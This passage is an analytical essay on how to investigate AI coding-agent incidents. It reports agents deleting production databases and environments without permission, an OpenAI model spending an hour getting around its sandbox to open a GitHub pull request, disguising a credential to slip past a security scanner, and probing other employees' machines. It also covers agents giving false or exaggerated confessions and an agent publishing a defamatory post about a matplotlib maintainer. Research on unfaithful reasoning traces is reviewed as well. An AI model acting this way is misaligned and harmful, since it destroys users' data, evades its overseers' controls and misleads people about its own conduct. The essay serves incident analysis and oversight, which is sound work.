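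PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reprints a list that the agent headed "how this happened". The first item is that the agent "saw empty database queries", the second is that it panicked, and the fourth is that it ran the destructive command, `db:push`. If that order is right, the database looked empty before the agent ran the command that supposedly emptied it. The queries may have failed or gone to the wrong place, or an earlier action may have removed the data. A database log showing when the tables disappeared would distinguish between these explanations, but Masad's post does not include one.

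The agent's stated motive also changes. In one message it attributed the command to panic, while Analytics India Magazine reports that it had also assumed the push would be safe. Both could be true of a person, but they suggest different remedies. Better documentation might correct a mistaken belief about what `db:push` does. It is hard to say what remedy panic in a language model would call for, or what observation would show that it had occurred.

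The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months" of work. Lemkin had been building on Replit for nine days, although he may have collected the contacts earlier. 80 Level nonetheless reported that he had spent months on the database. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the AI's "own logs" confirmed an irreversible deletion, but these were the agent's messages rather than logs, and the deletion could be reversed.

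Lemkin's wording may have shaped some of the agent's admission. He asked, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent answered yes and repeated nearly every word. It described its own disobedience but didn't mention the shared database or the unenforceable freeze, which Lemkin hadn't mentioned either. Someone investigating who could have prevented the loss would learn more from Masad's short post than from the agent's whole admission.

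### How a model produces an explanation

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the harness sends the model the transcript of the conversation, followed by the question. The model generates its answer the same way it generates any other text. It can accurately copy a command and its output if they are in the transcript. It can also write a reason that the transcript doesn't contain, because its training data includes many accounts of human mistakes, which usually include a reason.

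*ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, a post on the blog AI Weirdness, shows the extreme case. The blogger opened a new conversation and got ChatGPT to apologise for advice about hiring a giraffe. ChatGPT had never given that advice and had no earlier conversation to consult.

An agent with a full transcript is better able to explain its actions. Processing the same text again also makes the model recompute much of the internal state it had when it chose the command, so an accurate report of its reasons is possible in principle. Experiments are needed to determine whether models actually produce such reports.

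Three pieces of text from a session therefore need separate treatment, even when they appear in the same window:

- A tool call shows what the agent did, and the platform's audit log can confirm it.
- A reasoning trace comes before the tool call. The model writes it without knowing how the action will turn out, and the trace becomes part of the text from which the model produces the call.
- An explanation comes after the damage, usually in answer to an upset person. It cannot have influenced the act.

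Lemkin's screenshots and Crane's quotation record agents' explanations of what they did. A rollback can destroy better evidence. According to the documentation that The Stack quotes, a Replit rollback discards the "AI conversation context" along with the database changes. The rollback that recovered Lemkin's data may therefore also have removed the deletion from the agent's working history, though Replit may have kept another copy.

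### Tests of explanations and reasoning traces

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models' explanations by planting a reason for an answer and then asking the model to explain that answer. They gave three openly available models 50 requests, such as one for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each request had an expected item, here Einstein, that appeared in over 99% of ordinary answers.

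The researchers then began the model's reasoning trace with a hint telling it to leave the item out, and let the model continue as though it had written the hint itself. Extreme hints gave hatred of humans as the reason, while plausible hints gave a milder one, such as the use of Einstein's name by pseudo-scientific groups. The researchers collected 100 answers for each combination of request, model and condition, or 45,000 in all. Afterwards they asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item, and counted its explanation as disclosure only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own.

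| Model | Expected item still appears, extreme hint | Expected item still appears, plausible hint | Discloses extreme hint | Discloses plausible hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The hints usually changed the answer, and the models usually gave some other reason. One reason given for Einstein was a wish to cover more fields. At least one answer that disclosed the hint described a private "think" section, so the model could apparently still read it. It is therefore hard to attribute the false explanations to a missing record of the hint.

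The disclosure figures may be somewhat too low. Hao and colleagues write in one place that they asked the follow-up question when the model had left the item out, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 answers with hints. If they asked it every time, DeepSeek-R1 often had no omission to explain, because many of its answers had included Einstein. Among the answers that did omit the item, its disclosure rate for plausible hints could then be as high as 63%. For extreme hints, the same correction raises the rate only to about 7%, so the main result still holds.

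In a smaller comparison, the researchers put the same hint in either the user's message or the trace. The model attributed the omission to the user when the hint was in the user's message, but treated it as its own decision when the hint was in the trace. This matters for assigning blame because an agent's statement that it acted on its own initiative may depend more on where text appeared in its input than on where the idea came from.

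The experiment shows that models can write a convincing motive that had nothing to do with the result, and that someone reading only the explanation could not tell that it was unrelated. It does not show that either agent's stated motive was false. Writing lists is also very different from managing a database, and all three models are older than the one PocketOS used.

The same experiment gives more support to using reasoning traces as evidence, since changing the trace changed the answer in most cases. But it shows only that text in a trace can influence what the model writes next. A trace could still omit something that influenced the model more.

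Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this using a prompt *P*, a reasoning trace *C* and an answer *A*. When the trace is faithful, the prompt affects the answer through the trace (*P* → *C* → *A*). When there is also a shortcut from prompt to answer (*P* → *A*), the trace is unfaithful, and it can look sensible even though the model takes its answer straight from the prompt. For a coding agent, *A* would be the tool call.

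Evidence of such shortcuts goes back to 2023. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes tests in which Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning out, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler, then checked whether the answer changed. If corrupting the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on it.

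The summaries conflict on whether a more capable model's trace deserves more trust. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that Lanham and colleagues found more reason to doubt larger models' traces, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that larger models were generally more faithful.

There is also some evidence that reasoning traces can be faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which models trained to reason before answering were substantially more faithful than models without that training, though the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, traces also tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to do the task. An agent probably needs some of its reasoning to find a token, work out an API and build a request, but it may need none to choose deletion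 over asking for help, which is the choice an investigator most wants to understand.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that anyone who uses traces as evidence should first test whether the traces represent the decision process, by changing a step that ought to matter and checking whether the output changes as expected. An investigator could adapt this test to an incident. Suppose an agent's trace said "this volume belongs to staging" just before a deletion. The investigator could rebuild the session up to that point in a simulated copy of the system, replace the sentence with "I don't know which environment this volume belongs to", and run the continuation a hundred times. If the agent stopped to check in most runs, the belief had probably mattered. The investigator would need the same model, the same settings and the full trace. Operators usually don't have the full trace, so in practice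 the developer would have to run the test or help with it.

### Sorting the PocketOS confession

The agent's answer to Crane includes statements about both the session and a state of mind. A complete transcript that nobody, including an agent, had altered could settle several of these statements.

| What the agent wrote | What could confirm or refute it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The user's instructions in the transcript |
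| Its rules forbade guessing and destructive git commands | The full text that the harness sent to the model |
| It did not check whether environments shared the volume's ID | The tool calls, which would include any such check |
| It did not read Railway's documentation on volumes | The tool calls |
| Deleting a volume is irreversible | Railway's systems, and the recovery refuted it |
| It had violated every principle it was given | The full text of its instructions |
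| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | The reasoning trace, if the guess appears there |
| It wanted to fix the credential mismatch | The reasoning trace, with some support from the order of the tool calls |
| It did not understand what it was doing | Nothing |
| It should have asked first | Nothing, because this is a judgement and not a report |

The most useful statements in the agent's explanation are those about checks it did not make. If they are true, the agent had the means to check before deleting and didn't use them. Anyone with the session log can verify this without relying on the agent's account.

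The agent's claim to have violated every principle is probably false, though it looks the most damning. Crane quotes only two rules, and the one about git commands did not cover the deletion. A harness like Cursor's normally sends many other instructions, about things like formatting and file edits, and deleting a volume would not have broken all of them. Both this claim and the Replit agent's score of 95 out of 100 exaggerate in the direction the user already favoured.

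How one judges the deletion depends partly on whether the agent really guessed that the volume belonged to staging. If it misread an ID, clearer labels on Railway's side might have prevented the error, but if it never considered the environment, it would probably have ignored the labels too. Crane's post includes the agent's later statement that it guessed but no trace from before the command, so readers cannot tell from the post which happened.

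### What an admission is good for

Asking the agent is still useful. It can search a long transcript faster than a person can, and in the first minutes after a loss a rough answer may be more useful than a careful one. The Replit agent named a specific command, which gave Lemkin and Replit somewhere to start. An operator who learns at once which volume was lost can stop the agent, alert the hosting company and avoid overwriting anything recoverable. But Lemkin could have lost his data if he had accepted the same agent's false statement about rollbacks, so an agent's admission is a good reason to begin a recovery but not to abandon one. Lemkin told Fortune that if it happened again he would challenge what the agent told him.

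Developers may also be able to make admissions more reliable. Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior* quotes a report by MIT Technology Review that OpenAI researchers can get a model to produce a "confession", which explains how it carried out a task and, most of the time, admits to bad behaviour. Researchers can measure how often these confessions are right by setting tasks where they already know what the model did. Nobody has comparable figures for the answers that Crane and Lemkin got. Even a trained model sometimes fails to admit bad behaviour, so the absence of a confession would not clear an agent.

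The case for keeping reasoning traces is stronger. The tool call and the platform's log identify the deleted volume, but neither shows what the agent thought the volume was or what it thought the user wanted. A trace may be the only evidence of those beliefs. It may be incomplete, but the agent produced it before the damage, so neither the outcome nor an accusing question can have influenced it. An investigator can also compare it with the tool calls. If the agent wrote that it would check the environment first and no check follows, that discrepancy is a finding even if the trace does not fully reflect the agent's reasoning.

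Users who have only the chat window can get answers that are easier to check by asking the agent what it did instead of why. If they ask "Which commands have you run since noon, on which systems, and what did each return?", they can compare the agent's claims with the transcript and the platform's log. Most of the claims it makes in response to "Why did you do this?" can't be checked this way.

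## Statements by the companies that ran the agents

A company that runs a coding agent on its own systems can usually read the session transcript, audit log and permission settings, and ask its engineers what they told the agent to do. It also decides how much of this material outsiders see. In the PocketOS case, no single party had all of this information. Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published statements about failures in their own systems, and exactly what each company denied matters a great deal.

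### The Kiro interruption

In December 2025, part of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, stopped working for customers in one region of mainland China. The incident became widely known on 20 February 2026, when the Financial Times reported it, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary of that story, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells, to make some changes. Kiro decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

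An environment is presumably the group of servers, settings and services on which the system ran. Deleting one and rebuilding it from a stored description is a common way to clear a fault in cloud computing, so the choice was not absurd in itself. But anything that depends on the environment stops working until it is rebuilt.

Amazon published a correction within a day, blaming user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. Its spokespeople gave further details to the news sites The Decoder and GeekWire.

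| Point | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | A system that customers used | AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions |
| For how long | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| What made the change | Kiro, which chose to delete and recreate the environment | No description of the action |
| Permissions | AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them | The engineer had broader permissions than expected |
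| Approval | Nobody needed a second person's consent, though such changes normally require it | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| A second event | One involving Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding tool | It did not affect AWS |

These accounts conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. In its correction, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment or that the interruption lasted 13 hours, which is long for an interruption described as brief. Its claim that the event was small is plausible, since the event affected a reporting tool in a single region and the company received no customer inquiries about it.

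Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon. The disagreement is therefore about which part of the company it affected. Amazon had earlier told the Financial Times that no "customer facing AWS service" was affected, which does not rule out an effect on an internal service. AWS also told The Decoder that it had added safeguards "following these events", in the plural. The date of the second event is uncertain, because The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, puts both outages in December, while The Decoder places the second only in "recent months". No public account describes what Q Developer did.

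According to the Financial Times, Amazon circulated an internal post-incident report. Amazon's correction describes the Correction of Error process that produces such reports, but the company has not published this one. Readers have to weigh the accounts of unnamed employees against Amazon's, though both sides may have read the same report. GeekWire noted that Amazon had a commercial reason to defend Kiro because it sells agentic tools to AWS customers. The employees may have had grievances. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro and was tracking adoption closely.

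### Could any tool have caused it?

Amazon mainly argues that the incident could have happened with any developer tool, with or without AI, or through manual action. It told the press that the incident was "user error, not AI error" and that AI tools were involved by coincidence.

The argument is right about access. A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or a program can take on. If the role allowed its holder to delete the environment, AWS would have accepted the deletion from an engineer, a script or Kiro, just as Railway's server accepted PocketOS's token regardless of who was using it. A narrower role would have prevented the outage in all three cases. There is little reason to doubt this part of the argument, because Amazon can read the role's settings and the Financial Times' sources also described broad permissions.

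The argument doesn't establish how likely each of them was to delete the environment. Let *A* be the event that whoever is doing the repair has a role that can delete the environment, and *D* the event that they do delete it. The chance of an outage by this route is then

P(*A*) × P(*D* | *A*).

Amazon's argument shows that P(*D* | *A*) is above zero for people as well as for agents. To show that Kiro made no difference, Amazon would have to show that the probability is about the same for both. If, to use invented numbers, an engineer with this role chose deletion in one repair out of 1,000 and an agent did so in one out of 50, the same misconfigured role would be 20 times as likely to lead to a deletion when the agent used it. Amazon did tell the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That claim makes the relevant comparison, but Amazon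 published no figures to support it, and such figures would need to include the repairs that went well.

According to the Financial Times, Kiro chose the action that stopped the service, so calling its involvement a coincidence makes sense only if the engineer would have done the same thing without it. The claim still deserved more consideration than it got, because if most of a company's engineers use an AI tool every week, many of the company's outages will involve the tool even if it never causes any.

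AWS says that Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action unless the user configures it otherwise. The engineer may have seen the proposed deletion and approved it, in which case a person made the decision and "user error" is a reasonable name for it. Alternatively, someone may have changed the default, and Kiro deleted the environment without asking. In that case, the human mistake would have been giving the agent a general permission earlier, and nobody would have decided to delete anything that day. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which fits the second explanation better. Amazon has not said how Kiro was configured at the time.

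The word "user" can also mislead, because a vendor that blames user error usually means a customer's error. The user here was an Amazon engineer, working with Amazon's agent on Amazon's cloud, and the misconfigured role was also Amazon's. Whatever one concludes about the agent, Amazon is responsible for prevention. Calling the incident user error only shifts the blame from a product Amazon sells to an Amazon employee, and people often blame the nearest human in this way.

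Amazon afterwards added mandatory peer review for production access and, according to The Decoder, staff training. These measures are compatible with Amazon's claim of simple user error, though The Decoder thought they fit it poorly. A second reviewer catches people's mistakes too, and companies often tighten procedures after an ordinary slip. The Financial Times gives a stronger reason to doubt Amazon's account. It reports that such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but that the engineers in these cases didn't need it. If so, work done through an agent had escaped a check that Amazon already applied to other work. An engineer acting by hand would then have needed an approval that Kiro did not, and Amazon's claim that any manual action could have had the same result would be wrong, or at least incomplete. The approval rules in force in December would settle this, but Amazon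 has not released them.

### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

Three weeks after the Kiro story, Amazon disputed another report about AI and outages, this time on its shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes four high-severity incidents in one week. In the worst, shoppers could not check out, see prices or reach their account information for six hours. Amazon discussed the problems at a meeting on Tuesday 10 March.

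An internal document prepared for that meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents" going back to the third quarter, which would be the summer of 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, it also listed staff's use of generative AI before Amazon had fully worked out how to use it safely. Somebody removed the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. According to Roytburg, the Financial Times saw both versions, while a later Fortune article credits CNBC with reporting the deletion. Both outlets viewed internal documents, so the original wording is well established for leaked material.

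The deletion has attracted the most suspicion, but it is hard to interpret. Someone may have removed the words to keep an embarrassing admission out of a widely read document, or because they checked the incidents and found that AI had played little part. People write the document for such a meeting before they discuss the causes, so an early draft may contain guesses. The edit history would show who removed the words and when, and perhaps why. Without it, the deletion is evidence that at least one person at Amazon thought AI-assisted changes were part of the problem and that at least one person didn't want the document to include that.

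Amazon replied publicly that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg quotes Amazon's sentence about the incident with "an agent" where Amazon's page has "an AI tool". Amazon may have reworded it. Amazon's published text does not make clear whether the tool could act by itself or only answer questions.

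The reply and the leaked document could both be accurate. The document was about a trend over two quarters or more, while Amazon's reply was about a few outages within one week. Suppose AI-assisted changes had contributed to eight of 20 incidents since the summer, but only one of those eight fell in that week. Amazon would be right that only one recent incident involved AI, even though the document was also right to mention a trend. "AI-written code" is also a smaller category than "Gen-AI assisted changes". An engineer who types a bad setting on an AI tool's advice has made an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code.

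The parts of Amazon's reply are harder to reconcile. Amazon writes in the first paragraph that the cause of the one incident involving AI was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. In the third paragraph, it gives the explanation about the AI tool and the wiki. If an engineer made a mistake because an AI tool gave bad advice, the tool was one of the causes, even if better safeguards would have contained the damage.

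How much the tool contributed depends on what the wiki page said. If the page stated the wrong instruction plainly, the tool only repeated it, and an engineer reading the page directly might have made the same mistake, though they might also have noticed an old date at the top. Amazon's word "inferred" suggests that the tool worked the advice out from something the page did not quite say, which would make its contribution larger. Amazon doesn't identify the incident. Roytburg's headline connects the advice with the site's crashes in general, and Tom's Hardware reports that Amazon attributed the six-hour disruption to an erroneous code deployment. It is not publicly known whether the bad advice led to that deployment.

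The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the Financial Times' claim that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Yet according to Roytburg, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, had written to staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to deployments affecting the most critical parts of the retail business.

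Those statements are compatible if the new friction applies to every change to a critical system, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Amazon therefore probably increased scrutiny of critical deployments, but a sign-off rule specifically for AI remains unproven. Amazon acknowledged only that it had updated internal guidance. It also wrote that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial assertions, but did not say which.

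The Financial Times called the meeting mandatory, as Rogelberg (2026) reported in Fortune, whereas Amazon called it a regular weekly operations meeting. It could easily have been both, and whether it was mandatory has little bearing on what broke the site.

Some secondary sources recorded the disputed version as settled. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents. Its summary, which is labeled as AI-generated, attributes outages in both the online store and AWS to code changes made with generative AI and to inadequate review of that code. Amazon denies that the incidents involved either AI-written code or AWS. The summary omits both denials, so a reader would come away more confident about the cause than anyone outside Amazon has grounds to be.

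### Evidence in public code repositories

Sometimes the company does not control all of the evidence. McLaughlin reports in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that in July 2025 an attacker added malicious code to Amazon Q Developer that instructed the assistant to delete data from customers' computers. Amazon was the vendor, and the customers who installed the tool were the operators.

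The source code of the Q Developer extension, the version that runs inside a code editor, was in a public repository, so outsiders can compare Amazon's statements with the code's history. They can see what text was added, when, and under which account's name, and when Amazon removed it. In a headline, McLaughlin criticises how long Amazon took to disclose the problem, and a dated history is a good way to test that complaint. The history can't show how many customers ran the altered version or whether any lost files, so outsiders still need Amazon's records or reports from customers for that.

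OpenAI's 2026 case is more unusual because the company volunteered an account of its own agent's misconduct and the agent had left something in public. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes a model that the company had built to work alone for very long periods and had released only to some of its staff.

One task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI calls this run an internal evaluation, but its consequences reached people outside the company. The model found an improvement to the training method. Contest participants are instructed to submit results on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as a pull request, which is a proposed change that anyone can read. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service,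 but the model followed the contest's instructions instead. Its sandbox, a restricted space meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, should have prevented the posting. The model spent about an hour looking for a way around the restrictions, found one, and opened pull request 287.

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it. Six successive record-setting submissions cite it, and they lowered the record from 3,030 training steps to 2,890. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, which a different company was evaluating on the same contest.

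Anyone can check pull request 287 and the later contest submissions that cite it. These can confirm that the posting existed, that it contained the method OpenAI describes, and that others built on it. The dates on GitHub would also show how long OpenAI waited before telling the public. But the posting itself would look like an ordinary contest contribution, and OpenAI is the only source for the claim that a model, rather than an employee, made it. OpenAI is also the only source for the instruction to use only Slack, the restrictions on the sandbox and the hour spent getting past them.

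There are decent reasons to believe the part of OpenAI's account that outsiders cannot check. The account makes the company's model look disobedient and its sandbox look weak. A company can also benefit from a story about its model's ingenuity, and this one supports OpenAI's argument that limited deployment reveals problems that tests miss. But OpenAI also described a case that left no public trace, which it could have omitted without any outsider noticing. According to OpenAI, the model was asked to solve a problem and tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised a credential to get past the scanner, and it stated this purpose in its reasoning trace and in comments to the user.

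OpenAI says the model posted to GitHub because it had conflicting instructions and followed the contest's. Elsewhere, it reports that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer, but it does not connect this to the posting. Better memory might be enough to fix the problem if the model had lost track of the Slack instruction, but it would not help if the model remembered that instruction and preferred the contest's. The transcript from just before the posting, including the reasoning trace, would help distinguish these cases.

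There is less evidence about OpenAI's repairs. The company paused internal access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and built a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small set of past situations and reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misbehaviour and missed only low-severity cases, but it gives no counts for either. The examples it classes as low severity include a model that tried to get into other employees' machines, and one that issued a command to stop every process it could on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it ran. These cases are minor if graded by the harm that followed, but someone who graded them by what the model attempted might disagree. PocketOS's agent also did something that would have been harmless if its guess about the volume had been right.

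The blogger thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing to build safeguards and for disclosing the problems in detail, but did not accept monitoring as a lasting solution when a model keeps trying to escape its restrictions. The praise seems deserved. OpenAI was the developer, tool vendor and operator, so it had nobody else to blame, and it published a more specific account of what its agent did than Amazon has for Kiro.

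### Microsoft's outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed worldwide and brought down much of Microsoft 365. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes and caused problems in more than 70 countries. Hospitals in Britain cancelled some operations, and the Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated losses of about $7 billion. There is no evidence that a coding agent was involved, but many people suspected AI before Microsoft gave any explanation.

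The suspicion rested mainly on a statement by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in April 2025 that AI was writing up to 30% of the company's code. Gongloff (2026), in *Microsoft discovers AI can't keep the email going*, gives the figure as "at least" 30% of new code. He adds that people online had compared it with the share of employees whom Microsoft had laid off or offered buyouts that year, but concedes that nobody could yet tell whether those employees would have prevented the outage. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* warns that when AI writes code faster than people can read it, a company may no longer have engineers who understand its systems well enough to repair them in a crisis.

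A company-wide average is weak evidence that AI caused a particular fault. If AI writes about 30% of a company's code, it quite possibly wrote any given faulty line, but the figure is no more reason to suspect AI in this case than in another. The share may also be much higher in some products than in others. At Amazon, by contrast, employees described a specific agent taking a specific action.

Microsoft posted on X on Friday 13 November that the outage was "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Nickelsburg read this as an attempt to dampen the rumours in *As Microsoft services return online, company says outage wasn't caused by AI*. Microsoft issued the denial before finishing its review, and promised a full report afterwards.

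The denial may not have been premature. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), Microsoft was already reversing the faulty change on some of its servers by 07:20 UTC that Friday, so it knew which change was to blame and could have looked up who wrote it. It is unclear whether anyone did so before the company posted the denial.

Microsoft's report followed on 20 November. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* traces the failure, on the basis of that report, to a change that Microsoft had enabled in July on its gateway servers, which receive incoming connections. The sequence was roughly this:

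1. The July change contained a hidden defect. Under certain loads, parts of a Windows process held each other up while waiting for the same lock, which is a device that lets only one of them use a resource at a time. The waiting used up the server's processor and memory.
2. Early on 12 November, a routing problem caused Teams, the chat and meetings service, to move its traffic automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online was using.
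3. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service.
4. When North American use reached its daily peak, servers began to stop responding. Their traffic went to the remaining servers and overloaded those, first in North America and then elsewhere.

The defect had been in place for more than three months without causing trouble. Charles Lamanna, who runs the products involved, explained that Microsoft's load tests tended to use weaker machines with fewer processor cores, where the problem is milder. He also said that the defect came from a fix prepared specifically for these gateway servers, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). This does not establish whether a person or an agent wrote the fix.

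IBTimes UK, El Cronista and Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) summarise the report's findings and describe in detail what the July change did. None identifies who wrote or reviewed the change, or mentions whether an engineer used an AI tool to draft it. El Cronista does write that Microsoft ruled out the use of AI tools, and IBTimes UK reports that the company said AI tooling was not the cause.

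That exclusion could mean that no agent had acted on the gateways on 12 November, which Microsoft could establish from its audit logs. It could also mean that no AI tool had helped to write the July change, which was what the rumours were mostly about. To establish that, Microsoft would need a record of how the engineer wrote the change, or reliable labels showing which code an AI wrote. The phrase "AI / agents" in the first denial is broad enough to cover both meanings, but Microsoft may have meant only that no agent had acted on the gateways.

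Some evidence counts against AI as the main reason the outage lasted so long. Reuters reviewed internal memos, which IBTimes UK summarises. One describes engineers working in a "fog of war", with diagnostic data scattered across several tracking systems. It also repeats Lamanna's remark that the component had seen "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", so its weaknesses were older than coding agents. Repairing each server also took five steps, including two restarts. A larger or more experienced staff might still have finished sooner. Unlike Amazon's leaked document, the memos as summarised do not contradict the company's public denial.

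Learning who wrote the July fix would settle the rumour but do less to prevent another outage. Whether a person or a model wrote it, tests on machines with few cores would probably have missed the defect, and the traffic would have spread from server to server in the same way.

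## Outsiders affected by an agent they did not run

Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft could look up what had happened on their own systems, but a person or organisation harmed by someone else's agent has no session transcript, no contract with the operator, and often no sign that an agent was involved. A volunteer programmer and an Australian government agency were in this position in 2026, and both know much of what they do because the operator in each case chose to come forward.

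### The post about a matplotlib maintainer

Volunteers maintain matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts in Python. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened pull request 31132 on the project. Willison (2026) writes that it answered a request, labeled "Good first issue", for a minor speed improvement. Projects use that label for easy tasks for newcomers. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, closed the pull request because the task was open only to human contributors.

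The account replied with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had researched him and accused him of bias and "gatekeeping", according to the AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* entry. In a passage reprinted by Cyber Magazine (2026), the agent claimed that he had felt threatened, had begun to doubt his own value, and was protecting his "little fiefdom". Like the agents' confessions, these are claims about a state of mind, but they describe Shambaugh's rather than the agent's own. A closed pull request could not support them, and the rule about human contributors is enough to explain the closure.

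The damage is harder to assess than the loss of a database because it depends on who reads the post and believes it, and restoring a backup cannot undo it. Press coverage then added new errors. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the news site Ars Technica attributed sentences to him that he had never written. He guessed that its writers had asked a chatbot for quotes, and that the chatbot had invented some because his blog blocks AI systems. Ars Technica admitted that the quotes were AI fabrications.

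### The search for MJ Rathbun's operator

Readers trying to learn who was behind the post had only the agent's public traces to go on. Willison noticed crab and lobster emoji in the profile, which suggested the agent ran on OpenClaw, a harness that uses the same animals in its branding. The account's name recalls Mary Jane Rathbun, a Smithsonian scientist who described more than 1,000 species of crustaceans, according to Longterm Wiki. Of the account's 28 code repositories, 26 were copies of other people's projects, mostly in computational chemistry and scientific Python.

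These clues identified the harness and the kind of work the agent did, but not who ran it. GitHub presumably had the details someone gave when opening the account, but it does not show them to other users. The AI Incident Database entry lists both the operator and the model as unidentified.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, without having been tracked down, and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. The operator apologised to Shambaugh and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before the agent published it.

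According to Shambaugh's post about this statement, which Longterm Wiki copies, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts so that it could not leak the operator's personal data. It says the operator also switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. These precautions protected the operator from the agent, but they also hid the operator from anyone the agent affected. Actions taken from an agent's own accounts don't point to any particular person, whereas the agent in the library example used the programmer's token, so its actions appeared to be the programmer's.

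Outsiders can check only some of the operator's statement. The copied repositories fit the stated interest in scientific software, and Willison had identified OpenClaw before the operator confirmed it. There is no comparable public evidence about the models, the virtual machine or the instructions. The claim to be the operator also needs proof. Posting from the agent's account would be good proof of control, though it would not reveal the operator's name to Shambaugh.

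The operator also shared the agent's SOUL.md, the file that describes its personality. It is evidence of how the operator wanted the agent to behave in general. If it encourages the agent to argue back, the operator could have expected trouble with maintainers without asking for an attack on one. But the file does not contain the messages the operator typed that day, and a copy shared later may differ from the text the model received when it wrote the post. Longterm Wiki leaves open even the simpler question of whether the agent's scientific specialty came from this file or from the model's own choice of projects.

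How much a human directed the post is therefore still unproven. The agent may have written and published it without any prompting. The operator may have told it to respond to the closure without asking for an attack. Or a person may have asked for the attack and blamed the agent afterwards. The operator denies this last possibility, but had a motive to do so, since most people would rather look careless than malicious. Willison took the agent's response to the closure as a sign of autonomy, but a person with a chatbot could produce a similar post in minutes.

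The session transcript from the operator's machine would show every message between the closure and the publication. The operator could edit that file, so a copy from the company whose model wrote the post would be better evidence. Switching providers makes that copy harder to find. One of the providers probably processed the text of the post, but an investigator would have to work out which one and ask for the copy before it expired.

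The operator bears some responsibility however this turns out. They had set up an agent that could publish under its own name without anyone reading the text first. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared, and Shambaugh notes that the operator did not explain why. Either the operator read the post during that time and chose to let the agent continue, or they were barely supervising it.

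### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, had not noticed the agent, so it did not have even an account name to start from. OpenAI was the agent's developer, tool vendor and operator.

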